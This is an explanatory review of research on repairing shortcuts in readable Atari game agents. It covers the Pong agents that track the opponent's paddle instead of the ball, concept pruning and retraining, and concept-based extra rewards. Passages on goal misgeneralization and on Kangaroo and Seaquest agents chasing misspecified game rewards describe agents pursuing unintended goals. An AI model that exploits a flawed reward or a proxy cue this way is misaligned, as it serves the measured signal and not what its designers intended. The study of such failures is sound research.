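# Repairing shortcuts in interpretable reinforcement learning policies by pruning and editing concepts

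## Shortcuts in game agents and policies a person can read

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes, and its return is the total reward it collects in one episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return. In a video game, the reward is usually the change in the score, so the return is the final score. Researchers most often test such agents on Atari 2600 games, using a software package called the Arcade Learning Environment, and most experiments on readable policies use these games too.

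A high return shows that a policy works in the game it was trained on, but not why it works. The agent may have learned a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a cue correlated with the one its designers intended. Such a rule works in training but fails when the correlation breaks. Most agents store their policy in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can look up which cue the agent uses. In the past few years researchers, many of them at TU Darmstadt, have instead written policies using named concepts, trees, programs or rules, partly so that a person who finds a shortcut can remove it by hand.

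### From the screen to an action

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split the policy into stages that a person can inspect one at a time. They call the result a Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent, or SCoBot. An object extractor turns the last few frames of the screen into a list of objects, each with its class, its position now and one step earlier, its size, its colour and its orientation. A set of fixed functions then computes relational concepts from those objects: the vertical distance between two of them, say, or the speed of one. An action selector picks a move from the resulting numbers. In the authors' notation the chain runs

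s → Ω → Γ → a,

where s is the screen input, Ω the list of objects, Γ the relational concepts and a the action. All information must pass through named quantities before the agent chooses, and this layer of names is the concept bottleneck.

Object extraction in these experiments is close to perfect because the authors used a tool called OCAtari to read the objects from the console's memory instead of recognising them from pixels. They also simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others by random errors of about 3 pixels. Agents with a neural action selector still learned comparable policies on every game except Kangaroo. A more serious limit is that the policy can only use what someone has listed. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Seaquest, a submarine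 game in which the agent cannot learn to act on its oxygen level if the list leaves out the oxygen bar.

The action selector can take several readable forms. A decision tree, as *MAVIPER* (2022) describes it, tests features of the state at its inner nodes and has an action at each leaf, so every decision is a path of yes-or-no answers. In one state of the game Skiing, a SCoBot steers right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels. Kohler and colleagues turn the tree into a tree program, a set of nested if-else statements in Python that a person can run and edit. Their trees also allow oblique tests, which compare a difference, such as player height minus ball height, with a threshold. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time and needs many steps to approximate the same comparison. A logic policy consists of rules that name an action and the conditions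 for taking it. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a summary page of this research, shows an example with weighted rules from a game in which the agent must fetch a key to open a door and can jump to dodge enemies.

### How a tree learns from a neural network

Trees are hard to train by trial and error. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) found that an existing method for learning tree policies directly failed even on cart-pole, the textbook task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The paper's own method, VIPER, first trains a neural network and then trains a tree to imitate it, an approach called distillation. The SCoBot work also uses VIPER.

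VIPER starts with a neural policy, the oracle, that has already learned the game. It records some of the oracle's games and fits a tree to the pairs of state and action. The tree then plays, and the oracle labels each state the tree reaches with the action it would have taken there. VIPER adds these labelled states to all the earlier ones, fits a new tree to the whole collection and repeats the cycle. At the end it keeps the best tree. The tree has to do the playing because its mistakes lead to positions that a strong oracle would rarely visit, and it needs examples from those positions to learn how to act in them.

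VIPER also weights each state s by V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return the oracle can expect from s, Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a, and the minimum is over all actions. The weight is large where one wrong move loses the point and small where every action leads to much the same result. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that DAgger, the older procedure VIPER builds on, uses only the oracle's actions and not this extra information. It is unsettled how much the weights help. Bastani and colleagues obtained trees an order of magnitude smaller with them, but Kohler and colleagues, working on the original Atari Pong, found that trees of equal size did about equally well with or without them.

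A policy's size also affects whether a person can read it. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify, and trees with several hundred nodes met that need. Kohler and colleagues object that no person can carry out the computations of a deep tree, and they worked with programs of 16 to 64 nodes.

In a SCoBot, the oracle is a small network that receives the same concepts as the tree. The tree copies the network's actions and will probably copy any shortcut the network relies on, so reading the tree can reveal the shortcut. But when two features are almost interchangeable, the fitting procedure may split on either, so the tree could test one while the oracle relies on the other. A suspicious line in the tree therefore gives a good hypothesis about the oracle, but confirming it takes an experiment on the oracle.

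### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down on their side of the screen and score by getting the ball past the other paddle. A game ends at 21 points, so the return lies between −21 and 21. The intended cue is the position of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues trained neural agents on the screen images and SCoBots on the concepts. The agents' returns showed no sign of a problem. The neural agents averaged 16.4 and the SCoBots 17.2, compared with 14.6 for a human reference and −20.7 for random play.

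The authors discovered the problem when they followed the decision path of a SCoBot's tree through a single Pong state. The tests depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly involved the ball. The authors then looked more closely at the opponent and noticed that it follows the ball's height with a small delay. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe the built-in rule that moves the opponent's paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle therefore also lines up with the ball most of the time.

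To measure how closely the two heights agree, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both positions every tenth frame. The Pearson coefficient, which measures how near the points lie to a straight line, was 99.6%. The Spearman coefficient, which does the same for ranks, was 99.5%, and the Kendall coefficient was 96.4%. Kendall's measure compares frames in pairs; leaving ties aside, 96.4% means that in about 98 pairs out of 100, the frame with the higher ball also had the higher opponent. Kohler and colleagues put the correlation at 99.9% but give no derivation. The correlation is probably somewhat lower for a skilled agent late in training than in random play, because a good player wins points by sending the ball where the opponent cannot follow, and the two heights must differ at those moments.

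Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a model's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on test data. Which one training finds depends on chance and on the model's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it tends towards. In Pong, θ₁ might be a policy that follows the ball and θ₂ a policy that follows the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that training favoured the opponent's paddle over the ball because the ball flickers on the Atari screen, which makes the paddle the steadier signal. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of the flicker.

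Earlier research on how Pong agents make decisions mostly used importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice. For neural agents, these maps highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, which seemed sensible because a person would watch all three. The maps show how much each object matters to the decision, but not how the network uses it. A policy that estimates the ball's height from the opponent's paddle can produce much the same map as one that aims for the gap the opponent has left. Blüml and colleagues claim that altering the game is the only way to demonstrate such a shortcut in a black-box agent.

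### Two altered versions of the game

A useful variant changes the training game so that the shortcut no longer works but the intended task stays solvable. If the variant is also harder than the original game, a drop in score may only reflect the added difficulty. Delfosse and colleagues used two variants of Pong. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball until the agent has hit it back.

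*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) explains how to build LazyEnemy without the game's source code, which is not public. The software compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier to tell which way it is travelling. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the software overwrites the opponent's height in the console's memory with the height the opponent had when it touched the ball. The console stores that height in two memory cells, but overwriting only one of them works, because the game rewrites the other at the next step.

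On NoEnemy the unrepaired agents collapsed. Neural agents and SCoBots alike, all trained on ordinary Pong, fell to about the level of random play, and neural agents trained with a different learning algorithm did much the same. For LazyEnemy, the *HackAtari* experiments of Delfosse and colleagues give figures for neural agents:

| Player | Original Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural agent trained on original Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
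| Neural agent trained on LazyEnemy | – | 18.1 |
| Human players | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | – | −20.1 |

The variant is clearly playable, since an agent trained on it from the start did very well. The score of the agent trained on original Pong fell by almost 29 points. The change did not hurt the human players, though there may have been as few as three of them, and they were poor at Pong compared with the agents.

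LazyEnemy is also the more informative of the two variants. Hiding the opponent removes an object that was present throughout training, so a network may fail for reasons that have little to do with the ball. LazyEnemy keeps every object visible and breaks only the link between the opponent's height and the ball's, at the moment when the agent has to position its own paddle. A loss of that size is hard to explain unless the policy relied on the link. The agent still scored about 7 points above random play, so the ball may have influenced its decisions to some extent.

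### Wrong cue or wrong reward

In Pong, the agent earns a point when it gets the ball past the opponent, which is what a designer would want. The fault lies in the cue the agent uses to do this. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in a three-dimensional world where an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the outset. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and accumulated negative reward, although it had only ever earned reward for the correct order.

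Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, where the agent keeps its skills in the new situation and competently pursues an unintended goal. They exclude cases where the agent breaks, as when the same agent got stuck in one place with its view of the world flipped upside down. Several of the papers on Pong use "goal misalignment" or "goal misgeneralization", but "shortcut" is a weaker claim and fits their evidence better. A score at random level on NoEnemy could come from an agent that competently follows the wrong thing or from one that has stopped functioning.

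An ill-defined reward causes a different problem, in which the agent learns behavior that earns reward but isn't what the designer intended. In Kangaroo, according to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor to free her joey from monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. In Seaquest, according to the manual, the player should retrieve as many divers as possible. Kohler and colleagues report that the game rewards the player for killing enemies but not for each diver saved, and that both their neural oracle and the tree program distilled from it failed to bring the divers they had collected to the surface.

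This kind of failure is visible even in the training game, where the score is high but the joey is still captive. The score is therefore useless for judging a repair, and researchers have to count something else, such as completed levels or rescued divers. Depriving the Kangaroo agent of a cue would not help either, because even with perfect cues it would keep punching monkeys, since it is rewarded for that. The two faults can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes of misspecified and misgeneralized goals in general.

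The distinction matters because the published repairs mix the two. Delfosse and colleagues use their work on both Pong and Kangaroo to answer a single question: whether guidance through concepts can mitigate common problems of reinforcement learning. Kohler and colleagues show their edits to the Pong and Seaquest programs side by side as easy corrections. A success on Kangaroo or Seaquest is evidence that a person can steer an agent towards a different goal, but not that a person can make it rely on different cues.

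### What a person can change

The published repairs come down to a handful of operations:

- Delete a concept, so that the policy can no longer take it as input.
- Add a concept that the policy lacked, or a reward computed from concepts.
- Substitute one feature for another in a tree program, for example the ball's height for the opponent's.
- Insert a rule that overrides the rest of the program whenever its condition holds.
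- Rewrite a rule of a logic policy.

Delfosse and colleagues use "pruning" to mean deleting objects, their properties, relations and even actions. This is different from pruning a tree or a network to reduce its size. The pruned Pong agent had to learn the game without the opponent in its input, while the edited Pong program needed no further training.

Each of these operations changes the policy for every state it later encounters. By contrast, the correction that people usually associate with concept bottlenecks comes from image classification, where a user can overwrite a concept value that the model got wrong, such as the wing colour of a bird in one photograph, and the model recomputes its answer. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, point out that such an intervention normally applies to a single input and is then discarded. They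 add a memory so that the model can reapply old corrections to similar images.

Even with a memory, this method only repairs concepts that the model has predicted incorrectly. The Pong agent receives the correct heights of the ball and both paddles but acts on the wrong one. Steinmann and colleagues attribute errors like this to the predictor, the part of the model that turns concepts into an answer, and give two possible causes. The concepts may be insufficient for the task, in which case someone has to add one. Or the predictor may have picked up a spurious correlation, as in Pong, which can be fixed by deleting the misleading concept or editing the line that uses it.

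## Deleting the misleading concept and retraining

The most direct repair is to remove the misleading concept from the agent's input and retrain the agent. Delfosse and colleagues tried this with their SCoBots in Pong, where the misleading concept is the opponent, and found that the new agent could play without that concept. The conclusions this result supports depend on where in the policy the concept is deleted and which test the new agent must pass.

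### The policy as a chain of functions

In mathematical terms, a SCoBot's policy is three functions applied in turn:

a = ρ(μ(ω(s))).

Here ω is the object extractor and ρ is the action selector. The relation extractor μ computes the relational concepts Γ from the object list Ω.

The relation extractor applies a fixed set of functions, F, which training does not change. Each function takes one or more objects and returns one or more numbers. In the Atari experiments, F included the distance between two objects along each axis and in a straight line, the speed and velocity of an object, the midpoint between two objects, and the projection of one object onto another's path. Another function turned colour values into a colour name. A person normally writes these functions, though a poster by Delfosse and colleagues suggests that a language model could supply them. F can also contain the identity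 function, which copies a property such as an object's height into Γ unchanged.

The action selector, the part that learns, starts as a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the policy, trains the network, and VIPER then distils it into a decision tree. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) points out that readable concepts are not enough if nobody can read the action selector itself. An early version of the SCoBot paper used a rule-extraction method for the distillation, but the version that Delfosse and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 uses VIPER. The switch does not affect the repair, because the user prunes the inputs before training starts.

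### Four kinds of pruning

A user can prune the chain in four ways. The examples are the ones Delfosse and colleagues give for Pong.

| What the user removes | What changes in the chain | Example in Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Objects or their properties | Ω shrinks, and Γ loses everything μ would have computed from the missing items | The two score displays; the colour values of each object |
| A relational function | F shrinks, and Γ loses that function's output for every object | The function that names an object's colour |
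| Some of the objects a function applies to | F stays the same, but Γ loses some of that function's outputs | The vertical distance between the two paddles |
| Actions | ρ has fewer moves to choose from, and its input stays the same | Commands that have the same effect as doing nothing |

For the Pong shortcut, it matters which of these the user picks. The suspicious tests in the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles. The obvious repair is to delete that distance, which, according to the paper, forces the agent to rely on features such as the ball's position. But if the identity function still copies both paddles' heights into Γ, the network can subtract one from the other and recover the distance. Deleting the opponent from Ω prevents this, because no later function can use an object that is missing from the list. The three moving objects in Pong form three pairs, and without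 the opponent only the pair of player and ball is left.

The experiment deleted the concept of the opponent itself. The retrained agent no longer received the opponent's position, but it could still infer something about the opponent from the ball.

### The Pong experiment

The new agent needs training because the old one fails after the deletion, as its collapse on NoEnemy, the variant with an invisible opponent, already shows. The old network was trained on inputs that included the opponent's position, and it never trained without that position.

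Delfosse and colleagues trained each kind of agent three times from different random seeds, for 20 million frames each time. They tested the agents every 500,000 frames and kept the best version from each run. Each of these versions then played 20 test games, for a total of 60 per kind of agent. The game software had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen, so that an agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

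The authors call an agent "guided" if a person has pruned its concepts or added rewards. On the original game the unguided SCoBots averaged 17.2 and the guided ones 17.5. To compare scores across games, the authors convert them to a scale on which random play is 0 and the human reference is 100:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

Random play in Pong scores −20.7 and the human reference is 14.6, so the unguided agent's human-normalized score is 100 × (17.2 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7), or about 107. The guided agent's is about 108. The deletion had no measurable effect on the score in the original game, since the raw difference of 0.3 points is much smaller than the spread of 1.9 points for the unguided agents and 1.8 for the guided ones.

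However, according to the paper's list of pruned features, the guided agent lost the objects' colours, orientation and speed, the straight-line distances, the midpoints, the path projections and two of its six actions, as well as the opponent. Most of these look irrelevant to Pong, and the agent did not need a separate speed because it kept each object's previous position and velocity. But the experiment made all these changes together, so we cannot tell from the scores alone what effect deleting the opponent had by itself. Perhaps it lowered the score a little and the simpler input made up for it.

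The unrepaired agent also used the ball. The part of its tree printed on the poster by Delfosse and colleagues contains several tests on the vertical distance between ball and player, but the last test before the paddle moves up checks whether the distance to the opponent exceeds 8 pixels. The old policy apparently mixed the two cues, and the new one had to rely on the ball for all of these decisions.

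### NoEnemy is no test of the pruned agent

Delfosse and colleagues report that after the repair, the guided agent could play both the original game and NoEnemy, where the unrepaired agents had collapsed. This is weaker evidence that the repair worked than it appears, because the two games are the same for the pruned agent. NoEnemy hides the opponent without changing how the opponent plays, so the ball and the agent's own paddle, the only moving objects the pruned agent receives, move just as they do in the original. The agent therefore gets the same inputs, picks the same actions and earns the same score, apart from chance.

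The agent would therefore pass NoEnemy whatever rule it had learned. Even a new shortcut based on the remaining concepts would work equally well with the opponent hidden. Passing does confirm that no information about the opponent was left in the input by mistake. The paper also concludes that an agent can play Pong without observing the opponent, and that neural agents should be able to do so too. This is right, but the score of 17.5 on the original game had already shown it.

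LazyEnemy is a real test of the pruned agent because it changes how the opponent moves. When the agent hits the ball in the original game, the opponent is usually close to the ball's height, but in LazyEnemy it is still where it last touched the ball. This changes which shots the opponent reaches and the heights and angles of its returns. The pruned agent therefore faces rallies it did not see in training, though an agent that follows the ball should cope with them.

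Even here, the pruned agent's score is hard to interpret. A lower score on LazyEnemy could come from a remaining shortcut or from shots tuned to an opponent standing near the ball. A high score could partly reflect a weaker opponent, since neural agents trained on LazyEnemy did slightly better on it than neural agents trained on the original game did on that game. A fair comparison for the pruned SCoBot would be another SCoBot trained on LazyEnemy from the start.

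The results on the two variants appear only in a chart without printed values, so any figure taken from it is an estimate. The written claims of success for the pruned agent cover the original game and NoEnemy, but not LazyEnemy. The only variant cited in the text as evidence for the repair is therefore the one that the pruned agent could not fail.

### What the agent gives up in Pong

The opponent's position misleads the agent about where to put its paddle, but it is useful for deciding where to send the ball. A player who knows that the opponent is near the top can aim for the bottom. Although the pruned agent cannot do this, its score did not fall.

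The way points are won in Pong probably explains why. The paddle is 16 pixels high, and Delfosse and colleagues explain that only the outer 3 pixels at each end send the ball at a steep angle. The opponent easily catches flat shots, but steep ones got past it about 78% of the time in their experiments. An agent can therefore win most of its points by hitting the ball with the edge of its paddle, without any information about where the opponent is. The ball's position also roughly indicates the opponent's, because the opponent follows the ball.

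The pruned agent's shots were not recorded, so this is inferred from how the game works. It suggests that deleting the concept lost the agent few points because of this particular opponent. An agent that could not aim would probably lose more points against a player who anticipated steep shots or waited somewhere other than at the ball's height.

Pruning also saves time. Training the Pong agent took 5 hours and 42 minutes with guidance and 7 hours and 41 minutes without it. Across all nine games, the average fell from about 12.5 hours to just over 7.5, and the savings were largest in games with many objects.

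### Boxing and Tennis

In other games the guided agents sometimes scored much lower than the unguided ones. The table gives the average return and its spread. It leaves out Kangaroo and Skiing, where the guided agents also received extra rewards.

| Game | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5080 ± 615 | 5043 ± 730 |
| Bowling | 106.6 ± 41.8 | 137.4 ± 24.1 |
| Boxing | 97.1 ± 2.2 | 69.0 ± 10.9 |
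| Freeway | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 32.9 ± 0.7 |
| Pong | 17.2 ± 1.9 | 17.5 ± 1.8 |
| Seaquest | 1055 ± 273 | 2411 ± 377 |
| Tennis | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Delfosse and colleagues argue that too many irrelevant concepts make a policy harder to optimise, so they expected pruning to help. It did in Seaquest, where the guided agent scored more than twice as much as the unguided one. In Boxing, the guided agent scored lower than the unguided one, by far more than the spread between runs can explain.

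A likely cause is that pruning left the agent with no information about motion. Boxing was the only one of the nine games in which the authors removed each object's previous position, and they removed speed and velocity as well. The agent knew where both boxers stood but not how they were moving, so it could not tell an opponent stepping forward from one stepping back at the same spot. Colour values, colour names and straight-line distances are less likely causes, because the authors removed them in all nine games and most scores did not fall. The actions cannot be the cause, since the guided Boxing agent kept all 18.

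This makes the loss of motion information the best explanation, but it is unproven because the agent also lost the midpoint and path functions, and the paper does not report a run with only the previous positions restored. That run would settle the question with little effort.

The Tennis results are harder to interpret. The guided agent kept previous positions, speed, distances and path projections. It lost velocity, which a network can work out from two successive positions, and 4 of its 18 actions, the ones that combine a diagonal step with firing. The unguided agents averaged 2.4 with a spread of 3.6, so their scores varied enough that a single good run could account for much of the average. The guided agents scored exactly zero with no spread. This looks more like a stalemate in which play never gets going, perhaps because the agent does not serve, than like worse tennis, which would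 probably produce varying numbers of points won and lost. The published scores are not enough to confirm this or to separate the effect of the missing actions from that of the missing concepts.

In Boxing and Tennis, the researchers deleted concepts they considered unimportant for mastering the game, rather than targeting a known shortcut. They were probably wrong to consider motion unimportant in Boxing, even though the game has only two players and simple rules.

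### When a concept is safe to delete

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing that human judgement with a calculation. Their criterion is meant for choosing a small set of concepts from a large bank before training a policy, but it also applies to deletion. A concept is decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions.

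The smallest example has four positions in a ring. Positions 1 and 3 give a reward, and positions 2 and 4 do not. If the agent observes only whether its position number is even, it can't distinguish 1 from 3 or 2 from 4, but this does no harm, and its return is 9.5. If it observes only whether the number is divisible by 3, it can't distinguish position 1 from positions 2 and 4, so it sometimes moves when it should stay, and its return drops to 9.1.

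To measure how much harm a confusion can do, the authors compare the values of the actions in two states. For states s and s′ they define the distance

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|,

where Q(s, a) is again the return the agent can expect if it first takes action a. If every action is worth the same in both states, the distance is zero and the agent loses nothing by treating them alike. The error ε of a set of concepts is the largest such distance between any two states that the set cannot tell apart. A theorem from earlier work on simplified state descriptions then limits the loss. The best policy that uses only these concepts falls short of the best possible policy by at most

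2ε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In practice this guarantee is very loose. Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.99, which makes the limit 20,000 × ε. Returns in Pong can differ by at most 42 points, so the limit is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.002 points. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter limit is hard to obtain. The criterion is more useful for thinking about a particular deletion. In Boxing, removing motion makes the agent confuse an advancing opponent with a retreating one, so the deletion is unsafe if the best response to each is different.

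In Pong, whether the opponent's position meets the criterion depends on the stage of the rally. Consider two states that differ only in the opponent's vertical position. While the ball is coming towards the agent, the agent has to get its paddle to the ball in both states, so confusing them does little harm. When the agent is about to hit the ball, the better direction for the shot may depend on where the opponent is, so the values of the actions may differ between the two states. Strictly speaking, then, the opponent's position is decision-relevant and the agent should keep it, but the equal scores of the guided and unguided agents suggest that it matters little in practice.

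The criterion does not identify the opponent as the misleading cue. It could just as well support deleting the ball, because the two heights are almost always close together in ordinary play. An agent given either height without the other will confuse few of the states that occur in training, so each concept looks nearly dispensable as long as the other remains. Whether a deletion is safe therefore depends on the whole set of concepts, and a user who deleted both because of two separate tests would ruin the policy.

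Starting the calculation from an agent that has already learned the shortcut creates a further problem. The definition of D uses the action values of a given policy π, and the selection algorithm of Raman and colleagues also requires the chosen concepts to separate most of the states in which π acts differently. If π follows the opponent's paddle, its actions will change with that paddle's position. The calculation would then rate the opponent's position as highly relevant and favor keeping the concept that the repair needs to remove.

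Their experiments do not test a repair of this kind. In Pong, the algorithm had to choose a quarter of 228 yes-or-no concepts, made by applying thresholds to positions, velocities and offsets, including those of the opponent's paddle. They compared the resulting policy with policies built from concepts chosen at random or by two simpler rules. With exact concept values, the algorithm was the best method in CartPole, Boxing, a grid world and a simulation of blood glucose control, but it did poorly in Pong. When a network had to predict the concepts from images and made some mistakes, the algorithm did as well as any other method in Pong. The SCoBot experiments used nearly exact object positions, so they are closer to the setting in which the algorithm did poorly. All the Pong scores come from the ordinary game, where an agent that relies on the opponent does well.

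A variant such as LazyEnemy could help the criterion distinguish the ball from the opponent. In LazyEnemy the opponent stands still while the ball approaches, so an agent without the ball's height would confuse states that call for opposite paddle movements, while an agent without the opponent's height could still choose the right movement. If the action values came from a policy trained on LazyEnemy, the criterion would rank the ball far above the opponent. But someone has to build the variant first, which requires already suspecting which correlation the agent is exploiting.

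## Adding relational features and rewards built from concepts

Deleting the opponent from the agent's input worked in Pong partly because the input still included the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. If it had contained only the separate heights of the paddle and the ball, they would have been hard for a decision tree to use. Repairing a policy may therefore require adding a concept as well as deleting one. Another option is to add a reward computed from concepts, which changes the behavior that training favors without changing the agent's input.

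### Many splits or one distance

Suppose Pong had only four rows, numbered from the top, and the agent should move down whenever the ball is in a lower row than its paddle. A tree that tests one feature at a time can get this right with six tests:

1. If the ball is in row 1, do not move down.
2. Otherwise, if the paddle is in row 1, move down.
3. Otherwise, if the ball is in row 2, do not move down.
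4. Otherwise, if the paddle is in row 2, move down.
5. Otherwise, if the ball is in row 3, do not move down.
6. Otherwise, if the paddle is in row 3, move down. If it is not, do not move down.

On a grid of paddle row against ball row, these tests trace a staircase along the diagonal. No smaller tree gets every case right. Each of the four states in which ball and paddle are level needs its own leaf, because a leaf that covers two of them also covers a state that calls for a different action. For example, a leaf that covers rows 2 and 3 for both objects includes the state with the ball in row 3 and the paddle in row 2. For the same reason, each of the three states in which the ball is exactly one row below the paddle needs its own leaf. The tree therefore needs at least 4 + 3 = 7 leaves, which require 6 tests. With n rows, the number of tests is 2(n − 1). A tree that receives the distance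 as a feature needs one test, "ball row minus paddle row is greater than 0", however many rows there are.

Delfosse and colleagues count 156 vertical positions in Pong, so an exact staircase would take 310 tests. The largest programs that Kohler and colleagues worked with have 64 nodes, about half of which are leaves. If the remaining 31 or so tests all went into the staircase, each step would be about 10 pixels high. That is probably fine enough to reach most balls with a 16-pixel paddle, but too coarse to hit the ball with the 3-pixel edge that produces steep shots, and it would leave no tests for anything else.

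Speed causes the same problem, because it is the difference between an object's current position and its position one step earlier. A tree that receives both positions but not their difference has to approximate it with another staircase of splits.

### Trees without relations

Delfosse and colleagues measured the effect of relational features by removing the relation extractor, so that the action selector received only the properties of single objects. Neural action selectors did noticeably worse in one of the nine games, Seaquest, while decision trees did worse in six. They attribute the difference to a network's ability to recompute distances in its hidden layers, which a tree cannot do. The experiment removed all the relational functions together, so it does not show which of them affected the trees' performance most.

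The oblique trees of Kohler and colleagues are a narrower test because they add only the difference between two features. Kohler and colleagues first plotted which action their neural oracle chose in different parts of Pong's state space, and found many diagonal boundaries between actions. They then fitted ordinary and oblique trees to the oracles for several Atari games. No ordinary tree came close to its oracle's score, even with many nodes. Oblique trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the oracle in six of eight games. They still fell short in Tennis, so pairwise differences are not enough for every game.

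Both experiments measured performance in the ordinary games, and neither tested whether a shortcut had gone. There is no reason to expect that adding relations would remove one. Adding the right relation makes the intended cue usable, but someone still has to remove the wrong cue. The SCoBot's shortcut in Pong was itself a relational concept, the vertical distance between the two paddles. A function that computes distances lets a tree follow the opponent as easily as the ball. The Pong program of Kohler and colleagues tested the difference between player and ball several times, but it also contained a test on the opponent's height.

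Adding every possible relation can also take too much memory. Kohler and colleagues represented Seaquest with 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs. Their program ran out of memory on Seaquest, Kangaroo and Space Invaders until they left out features that never change during play, which cut Seaquest to 54 features and 1,431 pairs. Some missing concepts are not differences between positions. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the agent has to find its way through a maze, and the object list may not include the walls. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that such games need other kinds of concept, perhaps the output of a path-finding algorithm.

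### A reward as a weighted sum of concepts

A designer can also use the concepts to pay the agent for behavior that the game does not reward, or rewards too rarely. Delfosse and colleagues write the extra reward as

R_exp = Σ α_g · g, summed over all concepts g in Γ,

where α_g is a weight that the user chooses for each concept. A positive weight rewards the agent when the concept has a large value, a negative weight penalizes it, and most weights are zero. During training the agent receives this amount on top of the game's own reward.

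The weights must be chosen carefully because the agent receives the extra reward at every step. In Pong, a point takes about 60 steps from the serve. Suppose the weight on the distance between paddle and ball is −0.01 and the average distance is 20 pixels. The agent loses 0.2 per step, or 12 in total, over a point that is worth only 1. Training with that weight would mostly teach the agent to stay near the ball rather than to win.

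### Pong: paying for closeness to the ball

The authors first used such a reward to make success in Pong less rare. An untrained agent wins a point only by accident. They estimate that the edge of its paddle meets the ball in about 6 of 156 positions, and that the resulting steep shot gets past the opponent 78% of the time. This gives the agent a 3% chance of winning a point on each attempt, so it needs about 33 attempts to win one. At 60 steps per attempt, that is about 2,000 steps, close to the 2,230 they measured for a random agent.

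They then added a reward for keeping the paddle at the ball's height. The printed formula is just the distance, with no minus sign, but in *HackAtari* Delfosse and colleagues describe it as a penalty on distance, which fits the stated purpose. With this penalty, agents at the start of training produced a winning shot about every 820 steps, 2.7 times as often as before.

Delfosse and colleagues also remark that an agent trained this way did not rely on the opponent. If so, changing the reward can remove the shortcut without deleting anything. However, they give no supporting measurement, such as a score on LazyEnemy, the variant in which the opponent stands still after its shot. They also do not state whether this agent still received the opponent's position. If they had already deleted it, no agent could have relied on the opponent, regardless of the reward.

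The extra reward may not be enough, because an agent that follows the opponent's paddle is also close to the ball most of the time and so collects most of that reward too. The correlation between the two heights is 99.6%. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 positions, a guess based on the opponent's height is typically wrong by roughly 4 pixels. Following the ball directly therefore earns only slightly more reward at every step. This gives the agent a steady but weak incentive to stop using the opponent, whereas deletion makes using it impossible.

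### Kangaroo: paying for progress

In Kangaroo, the shortcut comes from the game's own reward, so a repair has to change the reward the agent receives. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys produced scores 4.5 times as high as climbing to the joey.

Delfosse and colleagues describe their extra reward as based on the distance to the joey, but their published code rewards movement along a route. The code uses the kangaroo's height to determine which of four floors she is on, then rewards steps to the left on two of the floors, steps to the right on the other two, and upward movement at a fifth of the rate. A step backward subtracts as much reward as a step forward adds, so the agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth. Whoever writes this reward must therefore already know the route.

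The guided agents completed the level in every test, but neural agents and unguided SCoBots did not complete it. The table gives the average return and its spread for Kangaroo and for Skiing, the other game in which guidance included an extra reward.

| Player | Kangaroo | Skiing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural agent | 790 ± 281 | −23,004 ± 10,333 |
| Unguided SCoBot | 2,777 ± 1,332 | −23,004 ± 10,333 |
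| Guided SCoBot | 4,050 ± 218 | −6,530 ± 3,326 |
| Human reference | 3,035 | −4,336 |
| Random play | 52 | −17,098 |

The guided agents also scored higher in Kangaroo, which is surprising if fighting earns so many more points than climbing. The unguided SCoBots had probably settled for fighting because it was easy to discover, and had not become good enough at it to score as highly as fighting allows. The guided agents therefore did not have to give up points to pursue the intended goal in this experiment, but they might have to if the unguided agents trained for longer.

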